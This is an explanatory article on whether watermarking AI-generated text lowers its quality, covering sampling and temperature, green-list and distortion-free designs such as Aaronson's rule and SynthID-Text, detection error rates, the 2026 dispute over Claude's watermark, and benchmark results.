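# Is watermarking AI-generated text worth a cost in quality?

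## What a text watermark is and what is in dispute

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, in the words that an AI language model writes. Its purpose is to let people find out later that a text came from a machine. A program that has the key, a secret number, can test a passage for the pattern and estimate how likely it is that the model helped write it. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini models since 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would do the same. Critics object that a company can hide a pattern only by choosing some words to fit it, and that this must make the writing worse. Whether it does depends first on how a language model produces text.

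### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's request and everything written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, and "sugary" is very unlikely. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* uses the same sentence with made-up odds, giving "overcast" a 55 percent chance. If the software always chose the most likely word, it would always continue this sentence with "overcast". Because it draws at random, the same request produces different wording on different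 days.

A setting called temperature controls how even the odds are. Suppose that "overcast" has a chance of 55 percent, "grey" 30, "windy" 14 and "sugary" 1. Halving the temperature makes the odds less even, raising "overcast" to about 73 percent and reducing "sugary" to almost zero. Doubling it makes them more even, so "overcast" falls to about 42 percent and "sugary" rises to nearly 6. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the choice is no longer random.

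### What a watermark changes in the draw

A watermark acts at the moment of the draw, and there are two main ways to build one.

The first way changes the odds of each word, using what Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes as a red and a green list. The software uses the key and the last few words to sort the whole vocabulary into the two lists, then makes green tokens somewhat likelier and red ones somewhat less likely. After "today was cold and", "grey" might be green and "overcast" red, so "grey" would come up more often than its natural 30 percent. The lists change with the preceding words, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout. Red tokens stay possible because a correct sentence sometimes requires one.

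The second way leaves the odds alone and replaces the source of the random numbers. Ordinarily those numbers come from a generator that nobody keeps track of. With the watermark on, the software computes them from the key and the last few words. The key can be pictured as giving each candidate word its own number at each step, with higher-numbered words chosen more often. Over many sentences, "overcast" still comes up 55 percent of the time, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers for the words on the page and see that they tend to be higher than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but an observer who knows pi could tell afterwards where the moves came from. Specialists call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over keys, it leaves the probability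 of each choice unchanged.

Claude's watermark is of the second kind, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Popular accounts often describe the first kind. Kaur writes in a CNN article, *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text?*, that the systems readjust the probability of each possible word. That is true of red and green lists, but it leaves out the feature behind Anthropic's claim that quality does not change.

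Both designs work only where the model chooses at random among possible tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends watermarking, accepts that if a model's output were fully determined in advance, any mark would have to make it at least slightly worse. The same limit applies to single tokens. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, so a watermark has no choice to influence. Entropy is the amount of free choice at a token, which is zero where only one token is possible and high where many would fit. Stories and letters have plenty of entropy, while code and lists of facts have less. Claude contributes almost none to a text it has only proofread, because a person chose nearly all the words. Every's explainer counts eight places in a 55-word paragraph where a similar word could have been used.

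### Three ways to recognise AI text

The oldest method of detecting AI-generated text is for a reader to judge from its tone or stock phrases that a machine wrote it.

A trained detector does something similar by computer. It is a classifier, a program that has learned from many examples to tell AI writing from human writing by style. Pangram is a well-known commercial one. Anthropic mentions two habits of AI prose that such programs can pick up, frequent use of the "this isn't X, it's Y" construction and overuse of the word "quietly". Because a trained detector relies on style, it needs no key and can work on text from companies that do not watermark.

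A watermark detector tests only how well a text's words fit the key, and ignores style. Puccetti gives an example with two AI-written continuations of a passage about a turtle, the diamondback terrapin. At each step the key labels half the vocabulary green, so about half the tokens in an unmarked text should be green. In the unmarked continuation, 51 of 91 tokens (56 percent) were green, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in eight. In the marked continuation, 72 of 100 were green, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 185,000 tries.

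The detector in this example flags a text only when its green count is at least four standard deviations above what chance predicts. If each token behaved like a separate coin toss, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would be flagged by accident, but this assumption is only roughly true of real prose, which repeats phrases. Longer texts need a smaller share of green tokens to be flagged. A text of 25 tokens would need 23 green ones, one of 100 would need 70, and one of 400 would need 240, or 60 percent. A faint mark that no test could find in a short message may therefore be easy to detect in an essay.

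Two numbers describe how well any of these checkers works:

- The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the checker flags. For a watermark detector it is the share of marked texts.
- The false-positive rate is the share of human texts, or of texts without the mark, that it flags wrongly.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate mean little separately. A program could reach a perfect detection rate by flagging every text, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging none. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold between those extremes, and a stricter threshold lowers both rates. Small differences in the false-positive rate matter when a detector checks many texts. At a university with 10,000 honest essays a year, a rate of 1 percent means 100 false accusations a year, and a rate of three in 100,000 means about one every three years.

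Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell University, told Kaur that a watermark provides statistical evidence that someone has to interpret, rather than a yes or no answer. Claude's key can only help to show that Claude was probably involved. It cannot show that a person or a rival's model wrote a text, and it cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. So a teacher who treats the watermark as proof of ghostwriting could be wrong about a student even when the detector has correctly flagged the text.

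Puccetti also covers methods that leave the text unchanged. A company can attach a signed note to a file (metadata), or keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies later (logging). But copying and pasting the text removes the note, and logging requires storing every user's output.

The value of a watermark depends on how many AI-written texts it identifies that other methods miss. Suppose readers and trained detectors together already recognise 90 of 100 AI-written texts, and a watermark detector recognises 95, including 8 of the 10 that the others missed. The benefit to weigh against any loss of quality is then the 8 additional texts rather than all 95.

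### What a loss of quality could consist of

Capability cost is any loss in the quality, accuracy, variety or usefulness of a model's output. In the public debate, a loss of "quality" can mean any of several losses, and a test that detects one can easily miss another.

When critics say that watermarking lowers quality, they usually mean worse wording, such as "grey" where "overcast" was the better word. But a watermark that changes the model's probabilities too much could also cause wrong answers, such as a wrong digit in a sum or a wrong symbol in a line of code. A reader who judges only the style would not notice these errors.

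A loss of variety is even harder to notice, because it does not show in any single answer. In some designs, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. That answer may be as good as ever, but a user who wants ten different ideas for a title can't get them by repeating the question.

The last possible drawback is slower or more expensive service. Anthropic says the effect on speed is negligible, and the price stays the same because the mark adds no tokens. Other designs need more computing time. WaterMax, one of the methods in Puccetti's survey, has the model produce several answers to the same request and keeps the one with the strongest mark.

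Puccetti grades the methods on two separate five-step scales, one for loss of text quality and one for added computation. Watermarking gets the second-best grade on both. For quality, that grade is "mild impact", meaning a change that human readers cannot perceive. Metadata, logging and trained detectors get the best quality grade because they do not alter the output. For computation, the second-best grade means that watermarking adds less work than computing the probabilities for one token. These grades are one expert's judgement of published research, not new measurements, and they do not separate designs that change token probabilities from designs that do not.

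### The opposite trade

Watermarking is meant to make AI text easier to identify. Many people want to make it harder to identify, and this may also reduce quality. A student may run an essay through a paraphrasing program so that a trained detector no longer flags it, but the program may turn good sentences into odder or vaguer ones. A company may want its chatbot to sound less like a chatbot, but this may steer the model away from the style in which it writes best.

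A finding about paraphrasing is not evidence about watermarking, or the reverse. If paraphrasing damages an essay, it doesn't follow that a watermark would have. The two are easy to confuse because both change the words of an AI text and both come up in arguments about detectors. Their one connection is that a thorough rewrite removes a watermark as well as the telltale AI style.

Recognisable style and usefulness may come from the same source. A reader's comment under the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* quotes an account of how Pangram works. According to that account, the hardest models to detect were GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models trained only to imitate human writing in general. Later training made models strongly favour some kinds of answer over others, which made them more capable but also gave trained detectors something to recognise. If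 that is right, making a modern model's writing blend in with human writing could mean undoing part of what makes the model useful, a loss that watermarking does not involve.

### The dispute of August 2026

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. The company was complying with a European Union rule, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that it applied the change worldwide. Many writers were angry. John Gruber argued in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so choosing words to leave a mark must make text worse. The blogger Michael Lopp called Anthropic's strategy "aggressively writer-hostile",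 and the news site 404 Media sided with the critics, citing Gruber and the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis. Mowshowitz and Aaronson supported Anthropic. Aaronson, who had developed an early watermark of this kind at OpenAI in 2022, replied that the text was already a random draw from many equally good versions before any watermark was added.

Four questions decide the matter, and the two camps mostly argued about the first.

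1. Does a watermark lower quality at all? The software developer Tim Bray, in *Text Watermarking* (2026), picks out as new and controversial the claim that companies can mark text cheaply and simply without harming it. If the claim holds, even a small gain in identifiability would justify the loss, because there would be none. If it fails, the size of the loss matters, and so does its form.

2. How well can a detector recognise marked text? The turtle example used a clean passage straight from the model. Real texts are often short, and people edit and translate them. It also matters who can run the test. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, pointed out in late November that most people still had no way to check a text for Claude's mark.

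3. How much does the watermark add? If trained detectors already catch nearly all AI text with few false positives, a second method has little left to find. It could still be valuable where a false accusation does serious harm, provided that its error rate is much lower.

4. How much unmarked AI text is already public? The software has to place the mark while the model is writing, so nobody can add it to text that is already in circulation, and models that anyone can download and run may never carry it. The larger that unmarked share, the less a missing watermark says about whether a person wrote something. It also limits a use that Susser and the historian Gili Vidan suggested to Kaur, which is to measure how much AI text is spreading overall, much as health officials test wastewater for a virus without testing each person. A count of marked texts would give only a lower bound.

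## Mathematical arguments about whether a watermark lowers quality

Whether a watermark lowers quality depends first on how it affects the probability of each word, and the best-known designs differ in this. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and the next word can only be "overcast", with a probability of 80 percent, or "grey", with 20 percent. Over 1,000 choices with these probabilities, each in a different passage, unmarked text will contain the likelier word about 800 times. A watermark can carry its pattern by shifting this count, which changes what the model writes, or it can leave the count alone and carry the pattern in some other way.

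### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design with green and red lists. In the simplest version, the software never writes a red token. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but this rule would forbid it about half the time.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore proposed a softer rule. A language model first computes a raw score for every token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. The soft rule adds a fixed bonus, written δ, to the score of every green token before the conversion. This multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, where e is about 2.718, and the software then rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1. If G and R are the total probabilities of the green and red tokens before the bonus, a green token of probability p ends up with

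p × e^δ / (R + G × e^δ)

and a red one with p / (R + G × e^δ).

With a bonus of 2, e^δ is about 7.39. If half the vocabulary is green, each of the two words is as likely to be green as red, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens their colours are practically independent. That gives four equally likely cases:

- "Overcast" is green and "grey" is red. The chance of "overcast" rises to 0.8 × 7.39 / (0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2), or about 97 percent.
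- "Overcast" is red and "grey" is green. The chance of "overcast" falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 7.39), or about 35 percent.
- Both are green, or both are red (two cases). The bonus cancels out, and the chance stays at 80 percent.

The average probability of "overcast" is now about 73 percent, down from 80. It falls because the bonus can add at most 20 points to a word that already has 80, but can take away far more. An even choice would stay even on average, but an uneven one becomes more even, roughly as if the model's temperature had been raised.

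A smaller bonus does less damage. At 0.5 the average is 79.4 percent, but the mark is much weaker. Even a bonus of 2 barely affects nearly forced choices. A word with a probability of 99.9 percent still has 99.3 percent when it is red and its rivals are green. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* that this rule gets the most green tokens into a text for a given limit on how far any one key may move the odds, so the distortion is not a sign of careless design. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. The limit applies to each key separately and does not require the changes to cancel out over many keys.

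### Aaronson's method

Averaged over possible keys, Aaronson's design gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned it. Aaronson first described the design publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, starting with the case in which several tokens are equally likely. In that case, the software picks the token with the highest number computed from a secret key, which looks like a uniformly random choice to anyone without the key.

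When the odds are uneven, the likelier token needs a head start of exactly the right size. The rule is to give each token a keyed random number r between 0 and 1 and to pick the token with the largest

r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. For "overcast" the exponent is 1/0.8, or 1.25. For "grey" it is 1/0.2, or 5. Raising a number below 1 to the fifth power shrinks it a great deal, so "grey" needs a very high number to win. If "overcast" gets 0.6 and "grey" gets 0.85, the scores are 0.53 and 0.44, and "overcast" wins. If "grey" gets 0.9 instead, its score is 0.59, and it wins.

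The proof that every token still wins with probability p takes three steps.

1. Call a token's score s. The score is at most x exactly when r is at most x^p. Because r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is x^p. The probability density of the score at x, which is the rate at which x^p grows, is therefore p × x^(p−1).
2. For the token to win with a score of x, every rival must score less than x. A rival with probability q does so with a chance of x^q. Multiplying these chances for all the rivals adds up their exponents, and since all the probabilities sum to 1, the product is x^(1−p).
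3. The density of winning with a score of x is then p × x^(p−1) × x^(1−p), which is simply p. Summing this constant over all scores from 0 to 1 gives p.

In the 80/20 case, if "overcast" gets the number r, it is chosen whenever the number for "grey" is below r^(1/4). The average of r^(1/4) between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.8, which matches the original probability of "overcast".

*CertMark* (2026) reaches the same result by treating the draw as a race. Each token arrives after a random waiting time, likelier tokens tend to arrive sooner, and the first to arrive is chosen. The proof also covers the case where only one token is possible, so it is always chosen. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that Aaronson's rule is essentially the only one that preserves the model's probabilities among rules that score each token from its own probability and random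 number and that still work when two tokens are merged into one.

The watermark is in the choice of passages that get the word "grey", which are those where the word's keyed number is very high. In the example, the winning word's keyed number averages 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key.

The proof assumes that the keyed numbers are truly random, but software calculates them. Aaronson uses a cryptographic function whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from random numbers without the key. Mowshowitz points out that ordinary text generation also usually relies on calculated numbers rather than truly random ones.

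### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is based, replaces the single keyed draw with a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens at random according to the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same token may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a number, which is 0 or 1 in the usual version. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher number advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The winners then go through another round with new numbers.

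Gloaguen and colleagues write one such round as a formula. A token of probability p and keyed number g ends up with

p × (1 + g − m)

where m is the total probability of all tokens whose number is 1. In the example, if "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" has a chance of 0.8 × (1 + 1 − 0.8), or 96 percent, because it loses only when both candidates are "grey". If the numbers are the other way round, its chance is 64 percent, because it wins only when both candidates are "overcast". If the numbers are equal, it stays at 80. The average of 96, 64, 80 and 80 is exactly 80.

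This happens because both candidates are ordinary draws from the model's probabilities, and until the keyed numbers are fixed, each is equally likely to win. Choosing between two ordinary draws by a fair coin toss gives another ordinary draw. The same reasoning applies to every later round. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the SynthID theorems that prove this for one round and for any number of rounds.

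*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives the default as 30 rounds. A real 30-round knockout would need more than a billion candidates for every word, but applying the formula 30 times gives the same result. Each round strengthens the mark by bringing the odds under a given key closer to certainty. After two rounds in which the words have different numbers, the chance of "overcast" is 99.8, 92, 87 or 41 percent, depending on the key, and the average is still 80 percent.

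SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes as stronger and more like a green list. One way to distort the odds is to let more than two candidates compete at once, because the theorem covers only pairs. If two of three candidates are "overcast", they have the same number, so they win or lose together. This gives the lone "grey" a 5 in 12 chance of winning, compared with 4 in 12 in a fair draw. In the running example, the average falls to 77.6 percent.

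| Design | Chance of "overcast", depending on the keyed numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 80% | 80% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 97%, 35%, 80% or 80% | 73% |
| Aaronson's method | 100% four times in five, otherwise 0% | 80% |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two candidates | 96%, 64%, 80% or 80% | 80% |
| SynthID-Text, one round, three candidates | 99%, 51%, 80% or 80% | 78% |

### One word, one text, many texts

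A watermark can preserve the probability of each word without preserving the probability of a whole text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of guarantee in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. A "step-wise" distortion-free watermark preserves the probability of a single token. A "weakly" distortion-free watermark preserves the probability of every possible complete text, provided the model writes only one. A "strongly" distortion-free watermark preserves these probabilities however many texts the model writes.

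The difference between the first two grades matters when a text repeats itself. Suppose the software computes its random numbers from the key and the last four words, and a long weather diary contains "day was cold and" five times, always with the 80/20 odds for the next word. In unmarked text, the same word would follow all five times in about one diary in three. With Aaronson's rule, the software computes the same numbers each time, so the same word follows all five times in every diary. Each choice has the right odds on its own, but the diary is more repetitive than it should be, and a reader might well notice.

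The remedy, known in the SynthID literature as repeated context masking, is to mark a choice only when its context is new and to use an ordinary random draw when the context repeats. Masking weakens the mark slightly but extends the guarantee to the whole text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* uses "distortionary" for a version of SynthID-Text without masking, so the label can refer to either of two changes.

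Masking also explains an apparent disagreement about Aaronson's method. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) call the method's use of preceding words "distortion-inducing". Wu and colleagues count it as distortion-free for a single text, but they assume that the software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead apply the same selection rule to numbers from a long secret list, starting at a random place in it, so a repeated phrase no longer brings back the same numbers.

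Masking does not restore variety between answers. Some designs, including Aaronson's rule, give the same answer when a user repeats a question, because the second answer starts from the same context and therefore the same numbers. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), SynthID-Text allows more variety because it leaves some true randomness in the draw, although each extra round reduces that randomness. Nemecek and colleagues note that software can also vary the starting numbers from one answer to the next.

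A related weakness is that the proofs average over all possible keys, while a company may use one key for everybody. If that key gives "grey" a high number after a very common phrase, every user whose text reaches that phrase with the same next-word probabilities will get "grey". The key could just as easily have favoured "overcast", so there is no reason to expect worse words. But across all users, "grey" would follow that phrase more often than it would without the watermark.

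Wu and colleagues measure this kind of bias by fixing the key and calculating how far the resulting odds are from the model's own. For Aaronson's rule, the average distance is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which in the example is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. The distance is about 0.15 for a green list with a bonus of 2 and 0.08 for a single two-candidate round of SynthID-Text. So under one fixed key, the green list stays closer to the model's odds than Aaronson's rule does, even though only the green list changes the average odds across keys. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between quality, diversity and the strength of the mark. They prove that if a design is required only to keep the odds on average, its strongest version always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

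Wu and colleagues also tested the effect, generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For summaries, they compared marked and unmarked answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Two unmarked runs differed by 0.30 on average. Text marked with Aaronson's rule differed from unmarked text by 1.89, nearly as much as text marked using a green list with a bonus of 2 (2.08). But these figures count differences in both directions, so 100 copies of one good summary would also produce a large gap. When they generated only one answer per prompt, Aaronson's rule showed no significant change, so the loss was in variety among answers to the same prompt.

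A company could get fresh numbers by using a new key for every answer, but then the detector would have to try every key. If testing one key wrongly flags three texts in 100,000, testing 1,000 keys wrongly flags about 3 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that some reuse is unavoidable with the schemes they study, and they prove that once keyed numbers repeat, the only strongly distortion-free watermark is one with no signal. Their own design lets the operator balance variety against detection. In their test, moving it towards more variety cut the detection rate from 95 to 41 percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

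### Undetectable watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) had already found a way around this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They define a watermark as undetectable if no feasible program without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even if it can send both models as many prompts as it has time for and choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Such a program could ask the same question 1,000 times and look for repeats, or it could grade the answers. If marked answers were worse in any way that such a program could measure, the grades would reveal the watermark, so an undetectable watermark cannot cause any such loss in quality.

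Their method starts each answer with ordinary random draws and no watermark. As the words appear, the software adds up how surprising they were, in bits. In the running example, "overcast" contributes 0.32 bits and "grey" 2.32. Once the total passes a threshold, the opening of the answer is so unlikely to occur again that the software can combine it with the key to compute the random numbers for the rest of the answer. A second answer to the same prompt will almost certainly open differently, so its random numbers will differ too. An answer with no real choice in it never reaches the threshold, and the software leaves it unmarked.

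Wu and colleagues list the scheme by Christ and colleagues among those that compute their numbers from only the key and a token's position. That description fits a preliminary version that Christ and colleagues sketch, which works for only one answer. The finished scheme also uses the answer's opening words, which keep the numbers from repeating.

The guarantee has practical drawbacks. The detector has no record of where the unmarked opening ends, so it has to try each possible ending in turn. Detection also requires a large block of the text to survive unchanged. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reported that nobody had yet tested the scheme experimentally and that it seemed likely to slow down generation. Theorists have since made undetectable watermarks more resistant to editing. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs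 one that survives many random word substitutions even if only a fixed share of the tokens are as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Neither Aaronson's original method nor the green list meets this standard. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists both as detectable, along with the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. "Detectable" here means that somebody without the key could notice the mark by querying the model many times, not that a reader could see it in an essay. Christ and colleagues understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold as long as nobody sees two texts that share a passage of a certain length. It would therefore cover most of what a single reader sees, but not what somebody gets by repeating a prompt many times.

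### Gruber's argument

In Daring Fireball, Gruber argues from four premises that the whole idea is wrong. He does not discuss grades of guarantee.

1. No two synonyms mean exactly the same. "He leaped at the chance" and "he jumped at the opportunity" are similar sentences with different shades of meaning.
2. Within the limits of time and computing cost, a model should give its user the best word at every point.
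3. A watermark makes the software choose some words because of a secret key.
4. Choosing words this way makes the best word less likely and a worse one more likely.

He concludes that marked text must be worse "by definition", and that the only question is how much. He applies this to Google's example, a sentence about favourite tropical fruits. He writes that "bananas" should appear there because it fits best, and never because it is on a green list while "pineapple" is on a red one.

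The first premise is sound. Gruber aimed it at Anthropic's remark that readers would seldom care whether a sentence said "overcast" or "grey", and that remark deserved the criticism as a claim about writing. But the mathematical argument holds even if the two words are not equally good. If "overcast" is much better, unmarked text still has "grey" 200 times in 1,000, and so does text marked by Aaronson's rule or by two-candidate SynthID-Text. Aaronson also writes that the many possible versions of an answer are all about equally good, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Some may be much worse, as long as the watermark doesn't make them more common.

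Aaronson directs his main reply at the second premise, arguing that the unmarked text was itself only one draw from "a cloud of probabilities". Mowshowitz thinks many critics imagine a single true answer that the watermark alters, although running the model again would have produced a different one. Gruber may want the best word every time, but he wasn't getting it before the watermark, so the watermark can't have caused its absence.

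The example also supports Mowshowitz's concession about models whose output is fixed in advance. At a temperature of zero, the software always writes "overcast" if there is no watermark. When "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, a green list with a bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of "grey" by 7.39. This exceeds the four-to-one lead of "overcast", so the software always writes "grey" in those cases. Aaronson's rule would leave the text unchanged and therefore unwatermarked.

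The fourth premise is true of the green list, where the chance of the likelier word falls from 80 to 73 percent, and to a smaller extent of a tournament with three candidates. It is false of Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament. With these two designs, the key may well lead to "grey" in one sentence where an ordinary draw would have given "overcast", and do the reverse in another, but the differences cancel exactly over all keys. Any effects on quality cancel too, even by a measure as subtle as Gruber's feeling for the difference between "leaped" and "jumped", provided that the measure doesn't depend on the key, as his doesn't.

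Gruber was describing green lists. He recommended an interactive essay by James Padolsey, who runs a program for rewriting AI text. A commenter under Aaronson's post pointed out that the essay demonstrates the green-list method and mentions the alternative only in passing. Aaronson called Gruber an ignoramus on the subject and accused him of dismissing a technical literature after a minute's thought. That was partly unfair, because Gruber's arithmetic is right for green lists, one published family of watermarks. But even green lists don't lower quality "by definition". The shift toward green-list words makes text worse only if the model's likelier words really are better, and we need tests to find out how often they are.

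### Temperature and purpose

Gruber answered the point about randomness a few days later in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. He accepted that models draw their words at random and that prose is better at a temperature of 1 than at zero, but argued that this randomness is there to improve the writing. Because a watermark's randomness has a different purpose, he believed that it must make the writing at least slightly worse. He had heard the reply that a watermark changes only the source of the random numbers. He hoped that this was true but thought it highly unlikely, and said that the companies would have published examples if they could prove it.

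This argument replaces the claim that a model should give its user the best word with a claim about purpose. The purpose of a random number has no effect on the text. If drawing words at random improves prose, that is because "grey" appears about 20 percent of the time instead of never, and numbers computed from a secret key produce "grey" just as often.

Without masking, Gruber would be right that keyed randomness can be worse than the ordinary kind, though for a reason he doesn't give. Randomness helps prose partly because successive draws are independent, which keeps a text from falling into loops. Keyed numbers lose that independence when a context repeats, as in the weather diary. Masking fixes this within a single answer, but not for someone who wants ten different answers to one prompt.

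Side-by-side examples of the kind Gruber asks for could not show whether a watermark lowers quality, because any two randomly sampled answers differ, even without a watermark. Detecting a loss would require comparing large numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

Anthropic says that code carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact, and Gruber takes this to mean that the company values precision in programs but not in sentences. Aaronson's rule and the tournament, however, treat prose and code the same way. The mark is faint wherever the model gives one token nearly all the probability, whether in a line of verse or a line of code. Where two words in a poem have similar probabilities, the watermark can affect which one is chosen, but without the watermark that choice would have been left to chance.

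One of Gruber's objections does not depend on the mathematics. He finds it offensive that anything other than his own needs should affect text written for him, and he would object to a secret mark even if it did not lower quality. Mowshowitz replies that any commercial model already reflects many decisions that its makers did not make for the customer's sake, including legal and safety measures. That may show that no product meets Gruber's standard, but a person can still hold it.

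The proofs also apply only to software that correctly implements the method they describe. Google uses the non-distortionary mode in Gemini, and Anthropic's explanation of Claude's watermark is consistent with that mode. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not disclosed which configuration Claude uses, how strong the watermark is, or whether the software turns it off where there are few plausible next words.

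## Benchmark tests of watermarked models

The proofs show that some watermarks preserve a model's odds on average, but they don't establish how much a green list harms the writing or whether working software behaves as the theory predicts. Researchers test this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a watermark and scoring the answers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, distortion-free watermarks changed average accuracy very little, though some made the text repetitive. Watermarks that shift the odds did more damage, especially at high strength and in small or specialised models.

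### Measures of quality

Perplexity is the easiest measure to compute. It is based on the probability that a second language model assigns to each token of the text. A perplexity of 5 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Researchers usually treat a lower perplexity as better, but repetitive text also scores low.

For a comparison in *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Base continue 500 news-style passages for 200 tokens each. This is a small model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They counted repeated three-token sequences and used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of outputs resembles a collection of human texts. All detection rates in this section are for a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

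| Watermark | Detection rate | Perplexity | Repeated sequences | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.92 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Green list, weaker | 96.4% | 5.51 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Green list, stronger | 99.8% | 6.65 | 4% | 0.96 |
| Aaronson's rule | 98.0% | 4.89 | 18% | 0.74 |
| SynthID-Text, distortion-free | 98.6% | 5.05 | 4% | 0.96 |

Aaronson's rule more than quadrupled repetition and made the output much less like human writing, although its perplexity was slightly better than with no watermark. With an older model, Llama2-7B, repetition rose from 1 to 14 percent.

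Perplexity is also a poor guide to accuracy. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested watermarks on medical examination questions. One of their designs has a setting meant to keep average perplexity from rising, but with it the accuracy of the medical model UltraMedical-70B still fell from 86.6 to 80.2 percent.

Researchers often score translations and summaries by counting the words and phrases they share with a reference written by a person. This penalises a good translation that uses different words, while a wrong number may barely lower the score. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports that its own watermark gave the best German-to-English translations of those it compared, scoring 9.9 out of 100 on BLEU, one such measure. That is very low for a capable model, so the ranking is weak evidence about translation quality.

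Comparing marked text with one unmarked version has a similar fault. *Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) tested watermarks on OPT-1.3B, a small, old model, and found that they kept the meaning but changed the style. Under one design, the share of texts with a negative tone rose from 47 to 68 percent. But the study compared each watermark with only one unmarked set, and two unmarked runs would also differ in style.

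Another language model can grade the answers instead. It can catch faults that word counts miss, but it also makes mistakes. Rieff and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and had a physician check 650 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 on the number of invented medical terms in an answer, but only 0.42 on the number of real terms misused.

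Task accuracy is the most objective measure, because a sum is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its tests, but it does not cover the text around the answer. *OpenStamp* (2026) found no significant change in the accuracy of a watermarked Llama-2-7b on three standard tests of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but such tests do not measure the quality of the model's paragraphs.

None of these measures covers variety. To measure it, researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly and compute self-BLEU, which counts the phrases the answers share. A high score means the answers are alike.

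### Distortion-free watermarks

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) report the broadest test of a distortion-free design on a fairly recent model. They modified Aaronson's rule so that the software switches at random between two keys, which restores some variety. They tested Qwen 3.5-27B, which reasons in writing before it answers, on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6 percent both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, where the watermark is stronger, the average was 69.1 percent with it and 69.3 percent without.

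The exception was code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score fell from 97.0 to 93.3 percent, a difference of six problems. Sander and colleagues found that in every problem the model failed only with the watermark, the answer left out a line that Python needs to recognise a type name, and the program's logic was not at fault. When they repeated the test with five different keys, the loss disappeared, and the marked model averaged 97.6 percent compared with 97.1 for the unmarked one.

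The repeat runs also show that the testing procedure can affect scores far more than the watermark did. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both versions of the model scored about 50 percent in the main run and about 87 percent in the repeat.

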